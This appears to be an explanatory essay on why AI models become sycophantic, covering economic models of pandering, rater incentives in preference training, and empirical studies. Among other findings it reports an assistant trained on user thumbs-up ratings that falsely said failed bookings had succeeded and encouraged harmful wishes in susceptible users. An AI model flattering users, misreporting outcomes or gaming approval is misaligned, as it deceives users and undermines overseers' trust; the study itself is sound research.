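Every answer in the model is an estimate, so the assistant can't say "I don't know". Adding that option wouldn't help if a reliable assistant always gave an estimate, because admitting ignorance would then show that the assistant was unreliable. Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, find that experts who care about their reputations are reluctant to admit uncertainty even when others can check their predictions. Their solution is to check whether the question was answerable, which only good experts can work out. If good experts also say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, uninformed experts can say it without necessarily revealing that they are uninformed.

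Expressing partial doubt may also prompt users to check an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined 489,283 pairs of assistant answers and user responses, and found that expressions of uncertainty were slightly more closely associated with checking an answer than with challenging it. In the experiment *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), how the assistant displayed its uncertainty changed how participants verified its answers. A company that wanted to avoid checks could therefore influence them through wording and design as well as through the answers.

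### Remedies

Removing rewards for agreement from training wouldn't remove the incentive that Cheng and Reshidi describe, because the company in their paper pandered without that reward. It could still reduce pandering that has other causes.

If users checked expected and surprising answers equally often, exaggeration would replace pandering, so Cheng and Reshidi don't regard even checking as a cure. In their example, though, the exaggeration does little harm. When the user checks a quarter of all answers, the weak model's error is £843, compared with £837 if it were honest. Users could check evenly by picking answers at random, although they would spend some of that effort on answers they had no reason to doubt.

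Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, recommends something similar for officials whose superiors investigate when a customer complains. A customer who wrongly receives a benefit won't complain, so an official can avoid scrutiny by giving people what they want. When this temptation is strong, superiors should ignore some justified complaints and investigate more cases without complaints. Officials then have more reason to refuse unjustified requests. Under some assumptions, however, superiors carry out more investigations than they otherwise would but correct fewer mistakes.

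Some evidence suggests that public officials avoid scrutiny this way. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk*, Leaver (2002) describes regulators who want to impress future employers. Firms publicize the quality of decisions that go against them, so the regulators protect their reputations by favouring the firms more often. The working paper *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* found that data on US electric utilities and their state regulators fitted this explanation better than the theory that the industry had captured the regulators.

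A company could also advertise its model's reliability separately for each topic. If it claimed a precision of 0.35 instead of 0.97 on home repairs, the stretch factor would be only about 1.08 even without checks, and D₀ would fall from 9.6 to about 0.001. The company would then have little reason to avoid checks, but it would have to tell homeowners that its model isn't very reliable on home repairs, and they might go to a competitor that made no such admission.

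## Where assistant training departs from the model

In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company decides how its assistant will report. Hörner and Onuchic start instead with the people who rate the answers. In their account of chatbot training, a rater compares two answers to the same question. One comes from a grounded system, which has the document, data or tool the question calls for, and the other from an ungrounded system, which can only invent something plausible. Developers reward the system whose answer the rater picks. If raters break ties in favour of the more extreme answer, and do so to the right degree, the grounded system tells the truth and the ungrounded system's inventions aren't biased toward what raters expect.

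Applying this result to real assistants takes five premises:

1. Training rewards the assistant for being picked.
2. The rater wants the better-informed answer.
3. One of the two answers comes from an informed system.
4. The rater knows how uninformed systems behave and allows for it.
5. Training finds the answers that do best.

If training rewards the answers raters pick and succeeds in finding them, assistants will learn to give those answers. People who expect assistants to echo their users and people who expect honesty to survive both assume this. Those who expect honesty to survive must also assume that raters want good information, that each pair of answers includes an informed one, and that raters notice when guesses cluster around the expected answer. If any of these further assumptions fails, an assistant may do better by echoing the user.

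### Two answers from one model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that scores two responses to the same prompt. Developers often take both responses from the assistant they are training, which can produce two different ones because its choice of words is partly random. If the assistant lacks the information that the question calls for, both responses are guesses.

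Suppose that neither surveyor has examined the cellar, and that one quotes £2,000 and the other £3,000. As in the earlier example, the £2,000 quote looks plausible to the homeowner half the time and the £3,000 quote a quarter of the time. They practically never look plausible together, so in the remaining quarter of cases she can rule out both. If she then tosses a coin, the central quote wins with probability

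0.5 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.625.

The two bills are equally likely, so £2,000 wins 62.5 percent of these contests without being a better answer. Hörner and Onuchic's tie rule doesn't apply here because it requires both quotes to be plausible.

The tie rule helps a little against a rival guess that could fall anywhere in the range. If the homeowner tosses a coin in every tie, £2,000 wins 54 percent of the time and £3,000 wins 42 percent. With the tie rule, they win 52 and 44 percent of the time. A gap remains because the rule fully offsets the risk of an extreme guess only against an informed rival. Training on such pairs of guesses would therefore move the assistant's guesses toward the expected answer.

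Comparing two answers from the same model can still train it to be accurate. If the model knows the subject but sometimes makes errors, a rater may notice an error and choose the other answer. The drift toward echoing the user arises on questions where neither answer reflects any knowledge.

Comparisons between different models are closer to Hörner and Onuchic's setting. The two answers on Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) usually come from different models, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). *Search Arena* (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on models that could search the web, and also included a model that couldn't. On questions that called for a lot of searching, a model's knowledge from training wasn't enough. In ordinary conversation, adding search did no harm and sometimes helped. Users therefore tended to reward grounding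 where it mattered, though it's unclear from votes alone whether they recognized better information or just liked how sourced answers looked.

Two different models may still not fit the theory. Hörner and Onuchic's general proof of honesty requires the less informed system to have only a noisy version of the other's information. Two companies' models usually each have information the other lacks, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

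A surveyor's reputation also affects which figures he quotes when he is guessing. Suppose the homeowner thinks one surveyor is twice as likely as the other to be the informed one. If the more trusted surveyor is in fact guessing, he can play safe, and in Hörner and Onuchic's equilibrium he quotes only figures between £1,500 and £2,500. A guesser with the weaker reputation still uses the whole range. So if raters can see which company made each answer, the more trusted company's assistant may have more reason to pander.

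Whether the adviser has a rival also matters. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models a single AI agent that reports how confident it is and a user who decides whether to delegate a task to it. It finds that honest confidence reports can't be an equilibrium in the final period.

Developers can also build pairs in which one answer is better by design. Lambert describes mathematics data that pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. To train a model to follow instructions, developers can prompt the same model twice, once with a constraint such as "start each sentence with the letter g" and once without it. They could also give a document to one copy of a model and withhold it from the other, but they would already know which answer was informed, so they wouldn't need a rater to identify it.

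### What raters look for

In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the rater tries to work out which system is better informed. Real raters often have a different task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe three sets of ratings. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response, as if they had written the request themselves. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may simply have picked the answer they liked. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. A well-informed answer is usually helpful, but an answer can also seem helpful because it is reassuring or easy to follow. The preferred answers in all three datasets were only modestly more validating on average, so raters might also overlook good information for reasons other than a taste for agreement.

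Another reason is haste. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters work under time pressure and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Such raters would prefer the quack who confidently echoes them to an adviser who says "I don't know".

Raters may also settle close cases in favour of whatever is familiar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research that found a bias towards familiar text, called typicality bias, in human preference data. Language models used as judges similarly favour text they can easily predict. These findings concern wording more than substance, so they don't prove that raters favour the expected answer when a question is factual. If the bias does extend to substance, raters break ties in the opposite direction from the one Hörner and Onuchic's equilibrium requires.

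Inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, Lambert asks whether someone other than the prompt's writer should rate the answers, to avoid sycophancy. A separate rater has less of a stake in the writer's opinion. But she may share the same popular expectations, and she usually knows less about the writer's circumstances, so she may be worse at spotting an implausible answer.

### From choices to scores

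An assistant trained with a reward model receives a score instead of the 1 or 0 that Hörner and Onuchic's advisers receive. The formula given earlier turns the scores of two answers into the probability that a rater will prefer one to the other. Developers fit the scores by minimizing the average of −ln P(chosen over rejected) across the rated pairs. Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If raters prefer the answer £2,000 to £3,000 in 62.5 percent of comparisons, its fitted score is higher by ln(0.625 / 0.375), or about 0.51.

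Suppose a reward model can identify plausible quotes as well as the homeowner can, and scores every plausible quote 1 and every other quote 0. Two plausible quotes then have equal scores, so the formula gives an even split, as a coin toss would. An assistant that is guessing scores 0.5 on average with £2,000 and 0.25 with £3,000, so training will push it toward £2,000. Giving equally plausible answers equal scores therefore reproduces the pandering that Hörner and Onuchic found under a coin toss. This inference from the formula is not one of their results, and it assumes that the scores include no bonus for surprising answers.

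Raters could put such a bonus into the scores by favouring surprising answers in ties, but not if they can declare a tie and developers then discard it. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers commonly reduce the ratings to a record of which answer won. *BA-DPO* (2026), which studies biases that raters share, removed the ties from a set of real ratings and used the remaining 30,847 judgments.

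A single score per answer also can't reproduce Hörner and Onuchic's main tie rule exactly. In the repair example, the homeowner picks £3,000 in 83 percent of ties, whether the other quote is £2,750 or £2,500. Fitting those choices requires equal scores for £2,750 and £2,500. But she also picks £2,750 over £2,500 in 74 percent of ties, so their scores must differ. Scores might still approximate the rule or fit one of the other tie rules that would work. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes more generally that such scores can't represent circular preferences, where *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*.

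### What raters know about guessing

Hörner and Onuchic's homeowner would notice if quacks began to favour £2,000. Real raters would have trouble noticing such a shift. They may see only a few answers to any one kind of question, and in Alysandratos and colleagues' experiment, most people who received no feedback chose the Populist even though they knew how he worked.

Training also delays their reaction. Lambert describes typical contracts in which a company delivers ratings in weekly batches over about six weeks. Until new ratings arrive, the assistant trains against a reward model based on past choices. If the assistant's guesses start to cluster around the expected answer, the reward model keeps rewarding them because it can't adjust as the homeowner can.

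Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, ask what a user should do if she can't predict how an unreliable AI adviser will behave. In their model, the adviser reports truthfully with a known probability α, and otherwise may send any message. The user chooses the decision rule that does best in the worst case. Dworczak and Smolin prove that she should take advice at face value if it would leave her belief within a "trust region". If the advice would move her belief outside the region, she should act as though her belief had stopped at the boundary.

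Suppose the homeowner puts the chance of a leaking pipe at 80 percent and can adjust her spending gradually as her belief changes. Her adviser knows the cause and is truthful with probability 0.8. In the worst case, he names the wrong cause whenever he isn't truthful. If he says "groundwater", the truthful and false reports are equally likely (0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), so she should act as if the chance of a pipe were 50 percent. If he says "a pipe", she should act as if it were 94 percent. She discounts the surprising answer much more heavily than the expected one. If his probability of being truthful were one half or less, she should ignore him.

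A person could sensibly follow both this advice and Hörner and Onuchic's tie rule, although they appear to conflict, because they apply to different decisions. Dworczak and Smolin's user decides how far to follow one adviser who may be hostile. Hörner and Onuchic's rater picks between two advisers who both want to be chosen, and favours the extreme answer only when both are equally credible. But a rater who was used to discounting surprising answers might also do so in side-by-side comparisons, and training on her choices would then favour the expected answer.

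### Selection without strategy

Hörner and Onuchic's quack chooses his quote by predicting how the homeowner will react, but a language model may not make any such prediction. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study how much information and discretion to give an AI system that may have the wrong objective. They point out that a system can effectively pursue a different objective from its designer's without being malicious, conscious or deceptive. This can happen when the system is trained on a measurable stand-in for the real goal, such as approval in place of accuracy.

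Suppose that an assistant with no information about the bill starts out answering £2,000 and £3,000 equally often. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, with weight β, for departing from the original model. The best model under this objective multiplies the original odds between two answers by

e^(gap / β),

where the gap is the difference between their scores. With the gap of 0.51 calculated above, a β of 1 gives £2,000 in 62.5 percent of answers, the same share as in the ratings. A β of 0.1 raises this to 99.4 percent. A slight lean among raters can thus become an almost invariable habit, although nothing in the calculation represents the homeowner or a wish to please her.

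Real training seems to amplify small biases too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) concluded that standard preference training magnifies subtle quirks in the ratings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports Liu's finding that supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers, while preference training reduced it. After preference training, repeated attempts all produced answers with the same meaning for 40 to 79 percent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions. A model that knows the answer should also give it every time, so this uniformity doesn't show that the answers moved toward what raters expected.

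Training doesn't always produce the behavior a strategic adviser would choose. The quack in the benchmark equilibrium spreads his quotes because bunching them would expose him, but training against fixed scores doesn't discourage bunching in this way. If two answers score equally, training gives no incentive to change how often the model gives each one. Training also can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives. Finally, the quack knows he is uninformed, but a model can learn to echo the user more on unfamiliar subjects only if its internal workings distinguish them from familiar ones.

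Rewarding the right answers may also affect how much a model learns. Autor and colleagues (2025), cited by Fudenberg and Liang, showed that training a classifier to reflect human preferences can weaken its incentive to learn, even if the training rewards the right choice of outputs. In Prendergast's model, a manager faces a similar problem when a worker studies the manager's opinion instead of the market.

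### Telling raters to favour the less expected answer

The theory suggests a remedy. Developers could tell raters to pick the less expected of two answers whenever both seem equally credible, and the raters would lose nothing by doing so.

The strength of the preference matters, however. Suppose the homeowner always picks the more extreme of two plausible quotes, and the informed surveyor stays honest. A quack who says £2,000 then never gets the job, while one whose quote is at least £500 from the middle gets it 25 percent of the time, compared with 20.8 percent under the calibrated rule. So quacks move their guesses outward, and she hires the informed surveyor 75 percent of the time instead of 79 percent. Hörner and Onuchic's rule avoids this, but a rater could hardly calculate the right degree of preference for each pair.

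Even the calibrated rule could distort a reward model's scores. As noted earlier, when we don't know which surveyor is quoting, £3,000 wins the job more often than £2,000 under this rule, so a reward model that couldn't distinguish informed answers from guesses would score £3,000 higher. The assistant would then be rewarded for the extreme answer in every case, although raters favoured it only in ties, and might learn to exaggerate.

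Raters may also confuse "less expected" with "odd". An answer that is extreme in Hörner and Onuchic's sense still has to fit what the rater knows, and strange wording or an eccentric opinion doesn't qualify. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that making a model's word choices more random increases incoherence more than novelty, and that quality falls when text is very predictable or very improbable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much diversity produces random, unhelpful responses. Raters who rewarded unusual answers without checking them carefully would encourage such responses.

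Exact ties may also be rare, because credibility is usually a matter of degree. Hörner and Onuchic consider a rater whose own estimate can be off by any amount, though large errors are rare. Her best rule still leans toward the more extreme answer, but she picks the moderate one when her estimate is near the middle. The quack then gives moderate answers too often, so the rule limits pandering but doesn't eliminate it. Lambert also asks whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values, which matters especially for an instruction as counterintuitive as this one.

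Developers could instead correct the ratings directly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added pairs of responses in which the one with an unwanted feature was marked worse. Retraining on these pairs reduced the reward models' average miscalibration by 6.9 percentage points. Similar pairs could target pandering by marking an expected but wrong answer worse than a surprising but correct one, although somebody would have to know which answer was correct.

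Fudenberg and Liang's paper suggests another check. Their designer fixes the share of patients in each group that the AI will treat, because totals are easier to audit than individual decisions. Similarly, if developers knew that groundwater causes a fifth of damp cellars, they could test whether an assistant blames it about a fifth of the time. An assistant that always said "a pipe" would fail, but so would an honest one that had no evidence and always gave its best guess. An assistant with no evidence could pass by blaming groundwater at random a fifth of the time.

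## Whether training on approval makes assistants agree with users

The simplest way for approval to teach agreement is for raters to prefer answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in the crowdworkers' choices that make up Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted the probability that a person preferred the first response as

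1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)),

where each φ is 1 if the first response has more of a feature, −1 if the second has more and 0 if they are equal, and each α is the weight of that feature. The formula predicted 71.3 percent of choices it hadn't been fitted to, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response a person chose. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points, but training can amplify small preferences. By the formula in the previous section, a 56 to 44 preference for agreement and a penalty weight of 0.1 would take an assistant from agreeing half the time to agreeing 92 percent of the time, if nothing else distinguished the answers.

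Some of this preference is justified, because users are often right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore graded the users' claims as well as the responses. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59 percent of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. When the user had made a valid factual claim, its win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment.

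The datasets differed more when the user was wrong. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable response won by a margin of 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to live approval because its votes come from people using an open website. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that even if ratings reward agreement only with valid claims, a model might learn from them to agree in general.

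Sharma and colleagues tested 266 misconceptions with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. A persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception outscored a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually outscored the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45 percent of the time. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also usually chose the explained correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. The endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts.

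### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training against a reward model makes an assistant agree more with false beliefs. Let *p* be the probability that the original model agrees with a user's false belief, and let β be the weight of the penalty for departing from that model, as in the previous section. Let m₁ be the average of e^(score/β) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over the correcting answers. Ideal training changes the probability of agreement by

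p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀),

so agreement increases exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

Suppose the homeowner tells an assistant that a pipe is leaking when the real cause is groundwater. Suppose also that the original model would agree with her 30 percent of the time, and that agreeing answers score half a point more than corrections. If β is 0.5, training raises the rate of agreement to 54 percent. If the original model would agree only 1 percent of the time, the same training raises the rate to 2.7 percent. Shapira and colleagues note that the amplification almost disappears when the original model is confident in its knowledge. But harder training can overcome this confidence, and a β of 0.1 raises the rate from 1 percent to 60 percent.

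The average scores of agreeing answers and corrections don't always predict which kind training will make more common. Suppose corrections always score 0.1, while one in a hundred agreeing answers scores 3 and the rest score 0. Agreeing answers then have the lower average, and gentle training with a β of 2 makes them less common. Stronger training with a β of 1 makes them more common, because the share of rare high-scoring answers rises by more than the share of other agreeing answers falls.

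Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers agreeing with it and 64 correcting it for each question. They scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions.

They then tested whether these scores predicted how selection would change an assistant's behaviour. They drew several answers from an assistant and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Even if only one answer in ten agrees with the user, keeping the best of 32 would produce agreement 97 percent of the time if agreeing answers always scored highest. In the experiment, drawing more answers increased agreement on questions where the reward model favoured it and reduced agreement on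 the others.

This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with Claude 2's reward model. When they used it for best-of-N selection, the assistant became less likely to adopt a wrong answer the user suggested, or to repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning, the assistant became more likely to repeat mistakes about who wrote a poem, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text. The assistant was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the ratings can't have been the only cause of its sycophancy. But Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly discouraged sycophancy should have trained it out.

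Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing such agreement is β ln(m₁/m₀). In the homeowner's case this is half a point, the amount by which agreeing answers outscore the others. The assistant would then agree 30 percent of the time, as the original model did. To apply the penalty, developers would have to know when a user was wrong and recognize even indirect agreement.

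AI models also do some of the rating, and the instructions they are given can unintentionally favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded responses that validated the user's views. For each value, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model with a judge that emphasized the value and another with a judge that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 percent for the copies trained to favour their opposites. This gap appeared for all 20 values and grew during training. However, the researchers had picked these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, emphasizing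 the value led to more inappropriate agreement than emphasizing its opposite in some cases and less in others.

### Training on users' thumbs

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows what can happen when a company adds users' ratings to the reward. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the assistant's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

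The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI thought these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Changing the weights of the rewards can make an agreeing answer score higher than a correction even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the correction scores one point higher on the main reward but 1.5 points lower on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. If the main reward has 70 percent of the weight and the ratings have the rest, the correction leads by a quarter of a point overall. If the main reward's share falls to 50 percent, the agreeing answer leads by the same amount.

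OpenAI's checks before release didn't reveal the problem. Its standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. None of the expert testers explicitly identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to give the favourable live tests more weight than the testers' doubts.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The episode is evidence from a real product with a very large number of users, but it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes.

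In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) isolated this kind of feedback by repeatedly training a version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. When users asked political questions, the assistant learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage harmful wishes, such as wanting to take drugs.

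Training on approval also taught the assistant to say false things that had nothing to do with the user's opinions. When users asked it to book something and the booking system failed, they tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error. They couldn't see the system, and the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

In a further test with the conversations about personal problems, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The assistant learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while behaving normally with the rest. A paid rater usually judges answers to someone else's message, so training on these ratings can only teach an assistant what pleases raters on average. Users who rate their own conversations also reveal who they are and what they think.

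Standard tests detected little of this. The assistant's sycophancy scores often didn't change even when every user rewarded harmful answers, and they were the same as before training when only 2 percent of users did. Adding safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training mix. Using another AI model to filter out problematic conversations stopped the false claims about bookings, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking.

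Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would rate answers, so the experiment shows how training on such ratings affects an assistant, but not how often real users give them.

### Agreement before preference training

If ratings were the main source of sycophancy, models should show little of it before preference training. Yang and colleagues tested this on their three openly documented families of small models. SycEval measures whether a model gives in to factual objections, and ELEPHANT measures emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing. They also used opinion tests, which measure how often a model sides with the user's stated views on politics, philosophy and AI research. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses at each stage of training.

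| Test | Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
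| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and three of those four were for OLMo 3. The largest increase after fine-tuning was 11.7 points on OLMo 3's opinion tests, and it came in the final training stage, which rewarded answers a computer could verify.

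Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuned models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. On the opinion tests, this figure somewhat understates the role of preference training, because a model that sided with the user at random would score 50 percent. Measured from that level, Tülu 3 had about 83 percent of its later sycophancy after fine-tuning, which is still most of it.

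The researchers also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They compared the models' internal activity when they chose an answer that agreed with the user and when they chose one that didn't, and found a pattern associated with sycophancy. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed the models' answers, although the effect was weaker in OLMo 3. The researchers then measured how strongly each training example activated the pattern. Fine-tuning and preference examples activated it to a similar degree on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. In all three model families, the preferred responses in the preference data activated the pattern more than the rejected ones, so this data favoured sycophancy to some extent.

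### Two ways of giving in

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training in OLMo 3 7B, one of the models Yang and colleagues had tested. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with short objections such as "Are you sure?" The model gave up 12 percent of its correct answers after fine-tuning and 32 percent after preference training. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals were more forceful and ended with citations, which may be why the fine-tuned model often gave in to them even before preference training.

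This increase had little to do with people's approval. For about half of the preference pairs, OLMo's developers took the preferred response from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning that a model can learn from the difference in quality. GPT-4.1 judged most of the other pairs. The larger Qwen model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and training on the contrast between them passed this tendency on to OLMo. OLMo gave in 35 percent of the time when Blank and colleagues trained it only on such Qwen pairs, and 0.6 percent of the time when they swapped the preferred and rejected responses.

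The pairs contained no examples of a model giving in to an objection, and they didn't reward agreement in general. When just one response in a pair endorsed the user's false premise, it was preferred only 10.6 percent of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce the tendency to give in, which suggests that it was spread thinly across the data. Preference training can therefore teach agreement even if nobody rewards agreeing answers. Votes might have a similar effect if people favoured a capable model that gave in easily, though Blank and colleagues didn't test this.

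Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, offer an explanation for some of the conflicting results. They tested 13 model versions from five families and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. Models deferred to a claim in the question even before they were trained as assistants, but their tendency to give in to an objection in conversation came mostly from that training.

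To study the first kind, they added a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's lead, which is the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to its own answer and to the suggested one. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if

push ≥ lead.

Suppose a model gives groundwater a probability of 90 percent and a pipe 10 percent, so groundwater leads by about 2.2 in log-odds. If the user suggests the pipe and this reduces the lead by 2, the probability of groundwater falls to 55 percent and the model keeps its answer. Had groundwater started at 70 percent, the same push would have lowered it to 24 percent and changed the answer. Counting changed answers therefore mixes up how much a model defers to the user with how sure it was beforehand.

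Training after pre-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20. Finished models therefore tended to change their answers less often than the original models, even when the suggestion pushed them just as hard. The original models already gave more weight to some sources, for example to a professor over a stranger who was usually wrong. The original and finished versions of a model ranked the kinds of claim in the same order in 196 of 200 comparisons.

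The results were different when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the original models mostly kept their answers. The finished models abandoned more than half of their lowest-confidence correct answers and between 6 and 52 percent of their highest-confidence ones. When the user named another answer, the models with assistant training switched to it 61 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 52 percent when the same suggestion came with the question. Several switched almost as often when their confidence had been high as when it had been low, which Yao and colleagues interpret as compliance, not a response to evidence.

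This compliance was already present after fine-tuning, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, while in OLMo 2 it increased at every stage. The three studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest, since all found that after preference training Tülu 3 gave in to objections less often and OLMo models gave in more often, although Yao and colleagues tested an older version of OLMo. Whether preference training increases this kind of sycophancy seems to depend on the data and methods used.

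### Open models and commercial products

These results can't rule out that users' approval made commercial assistants more agreeable. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role, but people's votes hardly influenced that training in at least two of the three model families. AI models judged or generated the preference pairs for Tülu 3 and nearly all of those for OLMo 3. The models studied were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and no company had trained them on live feedback from its customers.

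User approval may also have had an earlier effect, through the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizable part of this data, and that those models had already gone through preference training. If users' votes had made a frontier model agreeable, a smaller model could learn this by imitating it, and the effect would appear in the measurements as a result of fine-tuning. As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored a separate set of human preference data, which activated the sycophancy pattern less than either the fine-tuning or the preference data. But this result is little evidence about text written by preference-trained models, so the question remains open.

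Training on approval isn't needed to explain why models defer to claims in a question, since Yao and colleagues found this deference in models with no assistant training. Giving in to objections could have come indirectly from approval, or from fine-tuning data in which assistants apologize and cooperate for other reasons. The best-supported view is that training on approval modifies an existing tendency to agree. It can strengthen that tendency where the ratings favour agreement and weaken it where they don't, but removing this training would still leave a good deal of sycophancy.

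### What an assistant remembers about the user

A model may also agree more when it knows more about the user, even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users, each designed to invite agreement with a claim. They tested 14 models and counted how often each endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that called for correction or qualification. They then put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message, as an assistant with memory might.

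A profile that matched the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. Somebody else's profile made little difference, so merely having a profile doesn't explain the effect. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini).

The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. After a technical conversation of about 32,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), the rate was 2.4 points higher than with no added context. After an equally long conversation with the same fictional user, it was 3.5 points higher. Without a profile, personal conversations raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different user, while a technical conversation lowered it by 1.5 points. Conversation about people's lives and views therefore seems to encourage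 agreement somewhat, even when it reveals nothing about the current user.

The models stayed the same throughout, so new ratings can't have caused these increases. Earlier training on approval might have taught the models to use personal details in this way, but the experiment didn't test that. It also used invented users and messages written to provoke sycophancy, so the rates don't measure how often sycophancy happens in ordinary use. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

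### How deployed models compare

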